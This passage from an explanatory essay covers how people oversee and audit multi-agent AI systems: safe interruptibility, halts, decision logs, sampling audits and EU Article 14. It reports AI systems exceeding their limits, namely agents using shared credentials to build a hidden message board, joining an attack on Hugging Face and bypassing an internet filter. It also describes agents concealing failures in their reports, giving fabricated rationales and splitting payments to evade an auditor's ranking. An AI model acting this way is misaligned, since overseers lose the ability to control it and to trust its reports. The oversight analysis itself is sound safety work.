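Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

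If a person forces an agent's next action, the learning algorithm Sarsa includes that action in its estimate of future rewards, while the Q-learning algorithm does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. The proofs assume a finite number of situations, an agent that never stops exploring, and a probability of interruption that does not approach 1 too quickly.

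In a system with several agents, one may learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem using a different definition of safe interruptibility, under which interruptions must neither change how agents learn from a given experience nor prevent them from exploring. Agents that observe one another's actions can meet this definition under fairly ordinary conditions. Those conditions are not enough for agents that learn only from their own actions and rewards, but these agents can meet the definition if they detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

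These proofs do not apply directly to a director with assistants. Developers usually train language models on what the model did, which is closer to Sarsa, and the director does not normally retrain during a job. The director can also reason about a halt it has never experienced. The practical advice still applies. A developer who trains future directors or assistants on old jobs should mark the halted ones and leave them out, so that a halt does not count as a failure.

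*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks when a system would choose to leave its off switch working. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants but does not know the action's value to her, U. Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth

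E[max(U, 0)],

the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off.

Suppose the director is considering a payroll change that has a 60% chance of saving 100 hours and a 40% chance of losing 80. Acting at once saves 60 − 32 = 28 hours on average. Waiting for approval from a person who always judges correctly saves 60. If she is wrong with probability e, waiting saves 60(1 − e) − 32e, which falls below 28 once e exceeds about 35%. If the director is certain the change is good, it gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge.

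The result therefore depends on a robot that aims at the person's benefit, is unsure what that is, and expects her judgement to be good. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a language model will have any of these traits. The game also has only one robot. In a system with several agents, a director might be unsure and willing to wait, but not pass that doubt on to an assistant it has instructed to "write all 2,000 records". This is another reason to enforce a halt through permissions instead of relying on each agent's willingness to stop.

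### Pauses in 2026 and the terms for resuming

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that a halt may not last. During a test of hacking skills, agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials to create a message board. Zhan and colleagues, citing the company's report, write that monitoring flagged the activity but the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the store that held the board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 agents then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Perez notes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

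OpenAI then paused some of its own work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

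That condition leaves the decision to OpenAI's own judgement. Anthropic withdrew two models in June after a US government order that cited a way around their safeguards. Their return depended on a more specific step, training a filter that blocked the method, and Anthropic restored them in stages by 1 July. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments and found that only seven include binding requirements to stop and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

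Before the job starts, a company can set its own condition for resuming work after a halt. For the payroll migration, it could require the corrected script to reproduce last month's payslips for all 2,000 employees in the test copy. It could also name the person who will check the result and restore the permissions.

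## How people audit the director's decisions

The person who restores the director's permissions after a halt has to judge whether its earlier decisions were sound. An auditor makes the same judgment when nothing has gone wrong. She was not present for the decisions, so she depends on the decision log, whatever source material she can obtain, and the time her employer gives her to read both.

### What an entry in the log must contain

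An outsider can judge a decision only if she can reconstruct the choice the director faced. In the payroll migration, the most important decision was to accept the table that matches old fields to new ones. A usable entry for it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Treat every "rate" figure as monthly; sort the figures by contract type; ask the manager | The director |
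| Information seen | The mapping table, the assistant's note about mixed pay, 12 contracts | The software that opens files |
| Stated reason | "Contract type settles which figures are hourly" | The director |
| Delegation made | The second assistant gets the table, read access to a copy of the database and two hours | The software that sends messages and grants permissions |
| Check done | Compared the table with the 12 contracts | The software for the files opened, the director for the comparison |
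| Result | Table accepted; 50 converted records later match the payslips | The software that runs the test |

The auditor needs to see the options the director considered so that she can tell whether it rejected a better course or never thought of it. She also needs the information it had, to distinguish poor judgement from sound judgement based on a faulty file. The result alone can mislead her because careless decisions sometimes turn out well. For example, a director might accept the table without opening any of the contracts, and the table might happen to be correct.

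Entries also need links to one another. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining each component separately does not explain why a whole system failed, and that one failure in a busy system can produce thousands of these separate explanations. Suppose an employee is underpaid in March. The auditor has to trace the wrong figure from the live record back to the script, then to the mapping table, and then to the decision to accept that table. She can do this if the software numbers each delegation and attaches that number to everything that results from it.

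### The record of events and the director's reasons

Ordinary software can record which files the director opened, what messages it sent and which tests it ran. The director does not write this record and should have no permission to change it. But the model itself produces the reasons given for its decisions, and it can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence of such reasoning, and of agents whose reports conceal failures. The paper recommends checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions. For example, a company can check an assistant's report against the files it opened.

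The director's stated reason is still worth keeping because it gives the auditor a claim to test. If the director wrote that contract type determines which pay figures are hourly, the auditor can look for an employee whose contract and pay do not fit that rule.

Even a complete and accurate record may not show whether a decision was right. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Suppose two runs leave identical internal records, but one has kept to its goal and the other has drifted from it. A monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help. The researchers mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Nobody could have detected the fabrication from the report alone, and it came to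 light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

An entry in the payroll log might show that the test compared new pay with a file named "March payslips". The auditor has to get a few real payslips from the payroll department to check whether the file really contains March payslips.

### Reports condensed at each level

An auditor could read most of the log with four assistants, but would have to rely on summaries with hundreds. Critch and Krueger (2020) describe one such arrangement, which they call interpretable hierarchical reporting, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. AI systems would report to one another and to people, much as staff do in a company, where a chief executive reads short reports from a few managers, asks for details, and can question reports from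 further down. Some AI systems would work purely as "middle management", writing reports that people can understand.

Adding levels of readers is attractive because each level multiplies the number of assistants covered. If every reader handles ten reports, one level covers ten assistants, three levels cover 1,000, and five cover 100,000.

*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a system in which each worker reports what it has completed, its current status, when it expects to finish and anything urgent. Each manager combines the reports from the level below, estimates progress, and decides whether to continue or change the plan. The manager gets only a summary of the part of the job it is responsible for, so a worker may never mention a problem that it does not recognise as urgent.

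Warnings can also get lost as they pass up through the levels. If each level passes on a warning 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of warnings survive five levels (0.8⁵). The 80% figure is not especially pessimistic, judging by how often the AI chairs in Xie and colleagues' inquiry test left out witnesses' limitations.

Averages hide patterns as well. A summary could correctly show that pay matches for 99.8% of employees but omit that the four exceptions are the only people on night shifts. In that case, the script has a fault that will affect every night worker the company hires.

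Critch and Krueger themselves doubt that anyone can ensure such reports reflect reality and are not just rationalisations. They add that a company might put too few people in the hierarchy, to save time or avoid accountability, and that those people might be uncomfortable reporting the possibility of a rare catastrophe.

The executive's right to question lower levels is probably the most useful safeguard here. An auditor can pick a few assistants at random, read their original reports, and check whether their warnings appear in the top-level summary. If several are missing, she knows the summary is unreliable, even if she doesn't yet know whether the missing warnings mattered.

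### Approving beforehand or reviewing afterwards

A person can approve a decision before it takes effect or review it later. Approval can prevent harm, but it delays the work. Later review lets the person see the outcome and compare many decisions at once, but by then a bad decision may already have caused harm, such as paying employees the wrong salaries.

Regular users of agents tend to move away from approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

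Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. The rise in automatic approval also fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them.

In a separate sample from customers' own software, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified each action on its own, without seeing what happened later. They still suggest a workable division in which a person approves the few irreversible actions and reviews a selection of the others afterwards. In the payroll migration, that person would approve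 the first write to the live system and later review how the director chose its 50 test records.

### How many decisions to read

Suppose a share p of the director's decisions are bad and the auditor reads n of them at random. Each one she draws is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If she wants to meet at least one bad decision with probability c, she needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no greater than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives

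n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

If 1% of the director's decisions are bad, an auditor needs to check a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision. The length of the log hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, so 299 is enough whether the log has 50,000 entries or a billion.

The auditor also has to recognise a bad decision when she reads it. If she recognises a share r of them, p in the formula becomes r × p. If she recognises half, she needs to read 598 decisions.

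If an auditor recognises every bad decision she sees and finds none in a random sample of 299, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions are bad. If she recognises only half of the bad decisions she sees, the limit rises to 2%. In a log of a billion decisions, either limit allows millions of bad ones.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor's misses are random. If she misreads the "rate" column the same way the director did, she will miss every wrong decision that results from it, however many decisions she samples.

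### Choosing by stakes

Random sampling measures how often the director makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to find a rare decision that could do great damage. Suppose a log holds 1,000 decisions and one of them would give everyone the wrong pay. An auditor who reads 299 at random has about a 30% chance of reading that one. She would have to read 950 to have a 95% chance.

The auditor can do much better by reading the decisions with the highest stakes first. Software can rank decisions by how much money they move, how many people they affect, whether anyone can undo them, and whether they widen an agent's permissions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the dangerous decision is among the 20 ranked highest of the 1,000. If the auditor reads those 20 and 279 chosen at random from the other 980, her chance of reading the dangerous one is 0.9 + 0.1 × 279/980, or about 93%, for the same amount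 of reading.

Financial auditors use a method between these two, called monetary unit sampling. They draw individual pounds at random and examine the transaction each pound belongs to. On any one draw, a decision about £1 million is therefore a thousand times as likely to be picked as one about £1,000. The formula for n still applies, with p as the share of the money that depends on bad decisions.

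The ranking can place important decisions too low. Accepting the mapping table moved no money, and the director could have reversed it the same day, so software that ranked decisions only by their immediate effects would have put it near the bottom. A better ranking would also count how many later decisions depend on each entry, which is possible if the log links them. A director could also avoid attention by splitting one large payment into many small ones. The random part of the sample gives the auditor some chance of finding what the ranking misses.

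### How well people find the errors

The assumption that an auditor recognises half the bad decisions is close to what one experiment found. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

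In one study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. They had to add a pizza to an online order, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

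The researchers then tried three ways of condensing the agent's record and asked people whether finished answers were correct. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Each format had its own tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked sensible. Auditors could be reassured in the same way by a log that shows a director following a tidy plan.

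In the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared the new display with the original. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

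Based on the published averages, participants appear to have caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants wrongly rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the original display. They felt surer with the new display even though they missed just as many errors. With so few participants, even the time saved could be due to chance.

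The checklist may have added to this false confidence because it looked like an independent check. The researchers wrote it by hand to follow the agent's own reasoning, so it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

The participants could use the whole web, and many of them redid the task. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use. An auditor reading a director's log might have less to check it against, but may know the work much better than these participants knew aquarium prices. With the original display, participants took just under four minutes per answer. At that speed, auditing 598 decisions would take about 39 hours.

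### What supervising does to the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that these results are likely to get worse with time. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to handle the cases the machine cannot. The payroll auditor is useful because she has run a payroll, but after five years of reading logs she may remember much less about how payroll goes wrong.

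Approvals can also affect later models. A tired auditor may approve summaries because they sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains on it, the next director learns to write summaries like these. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, but assistants learn to satisfy a flawed checker through the same process.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. Much of their evidence on agents comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

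The researchers list many remedies, and several would suit a payroll department. The auditor could write down her own view before she sees the director's recommendation. She could run one department's payroll by hand each month to keep her skills. The person who approves the migration should not be someone who benefits from finishing it. Her employer could also watch for signs that she is tiring, such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant. However, the researchers warn that managers could use such data to monitor staff for other purposes.

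Planting known errors in the log is especially useful because it lets the company estimate r, the share of bad decisions the auditor recognises. Suppose the company plants 20 errors and she finds 11. Her estimated r is 55%, but with so few errors the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. Across that range, at the 1% rate of bad decisions used earlier, she would need to read between 388 and 935 decisions. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, and someone has to make sure no planted error reaches the live payroll.

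### Thirty thousand agents at once

Some companies already run far more agents than people could follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for the company's own research and engineering, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported the main ones. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours to review, a month's work for about 17,000 people.

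Anthropic has software check every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People receive about 50 of those transcripts a week.

Those 50 may well be the right ones, but people can only catch what the automated systems pass to them. A company that audits this way should therefore also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that nothing flagged. The sample would reveal common failures, but not ones as rare as the blocked decisions. To be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 47,000 decisions, an auditor would have to read about 141,000 decisions.

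The volume of AI work is also growing quickly at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's daily use of AI tools there at $2,400 in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could check whether the monitoring works as described, but they too would have more AI work to review than people can read.

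### Spending attention where it corrects most

If people can read only a small part of the work, a company might direct them to wherever their corrections improve it most. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, develops this idea mathematically. Suppose a worker gets a share s of its tasks right, a reviewer reads a share k of its output, and she catches a share d of the errors she reads. If someone repairs every error she catches, the share of correct output becomes

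s + (1 − s) × d × k.

In Azevedo's example, the worker is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors she reads, and the company wants 80% of the output to be correct. To reach that target, she has to read at least 85% of the output. If she catches only 54% of errors, as the participants in the Microsoft study did, even reading everything would bring the output to just 79% correct. This calculation is easy to do before delegating work, and it shows that review can't always make up for a weak worker.

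The full model assigns the most supervised work to tasks on which the worker succeeds about 75% of the time. Reviewers find little to correct when a worker is very reliable, and review brings diminishing returns when a worker is so unreliable that much of its output needs redoing. In its basic form, though, the model gives every task the same weight, so it would direct attention away from a worker that makes bank transfers almost perfectly, even if a single error could empty the account. A company would have to add the stakes of each task to the model. Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so its value in a real company is unproven.

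The most practical idea in the paper is what Azevedo calls masking. Suppose a worker is right two thirds of the time and its reviewer fixes 70% of the errors. The output is 90% correct, so the worker seems about 35% more competent than it is. A company that gives the worker more authority because of that 90% is relying on the reviewer. The log should therefore keep first attempts as well as corrected ones. The draft report on the payroll migration left out the conversion script's three early failures, which the company would need to know about before trusting the second assistant with a harder job.

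### Setting conditions in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the supervision before the work starts. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She would lose the benefit of having the agent if she approved every reply, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might discover too late that it had been revealing unpublished work.

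They propose that she write a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must consult her. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the agenda for next time. For the payroll migration, the manager could require the director to stop and call her if anyone's pay changes by more than a pound, or if two assistants disagree about what a column means.

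The pound rule is much stronger than the disagreement rule because ordinary software can enforce it. The disagreement rule relies on the director to detect a disagreement and flag it as important, and a director that has misinterpreted the job may do neither. Baum and colleagues identify four places where the scheme can fail: people may specify the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or the later inspection may miss the problem. Inspection still depends on a person reading logs, which has the limits the experiments found.

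The scheme makes clear that the principal must answer for the outcome. The researchers think she has to explain and justify what the agent did even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Their account is philosophical, and they have not tested whether people can write agendas that work.

### Keeping goals and sign-off for people

The proof about identical records leads Li and colleagues to ask who may decide what counts as correct. They accept that machines can do routine checks once someone has validated them, but say that people or institutions must authorise the goal and any change to it. Whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and power to refuse. In the payroll case, the director could decide how to convert split payments, but it could not remove the requirement to include the pensioners in the migration.

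Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. A company likewise remains answerable for the decisions of its director AI, whether or not a person signed off on them.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks may be. If each step is right with probability p, given that all earlier steps were right, L steps are all right with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target t, the company can allow at most

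L = ln t / ln p

steps between checks, rounded down. With p = 95% and t = 50%, that is 13 steps. A job of 100 steps then has eight checks. If each check corrects 99% of the faulty work that reaches it, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%.

The 99% figure is illustrative and far above what people achieved in the Microsoft study. With a correction rate of 54%, the same bound rises to 87%. Frequent sign-off by a person who recognises half the errors therefore gives much less protection than you would expect from the number of signatures. It can still be worthwhile just before an irreversible step, where catching one error may justify all the checks.

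### Testing the person who approves

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) proposed that an AI should have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks before approving, so the AI might need to teach her the background and even quiz her.

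Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". He expected strong pressure to drop it because it slows everything down. He thought a more serious flaw was that regulators would be pressured to protect jobs by forbidding AI systems from doing things they should be able to do.

A quiz has another weakness if the director writes it. If the director has wrongly told an auditor that the "rate" column holds monthly pay, the auditor will answer "monthly", pass the test and approve the error. Someone else should write the questions, working from the contracts and payslips. They could ask, "What did this hourly employee earn last month, and what will she earn under the new system?" This would test whether the auditor had looked at the evidence as well as the explanation. Such questions take time to prepare, so they suit a handful of decisions per job. Schulman reported no trial of the idea,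 but a company could test it by planting errors and comparing how many of them auditors catch with and without the quiz.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to intervene and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong.

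Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. The experiments justify the concern, since people can miss almost half the errors even when a display gives them everything they need to interpret an answer. Baum and colleagues believe that rules set in advance, along with conditions for calling in a person, are arguably in line with Article 14. That reading would help companies whose agents act too fast for anyone to approve each step.

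The article covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. A system that copied payroll records would probably not qualify, but a director that decided whom to promote or dismiss would. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
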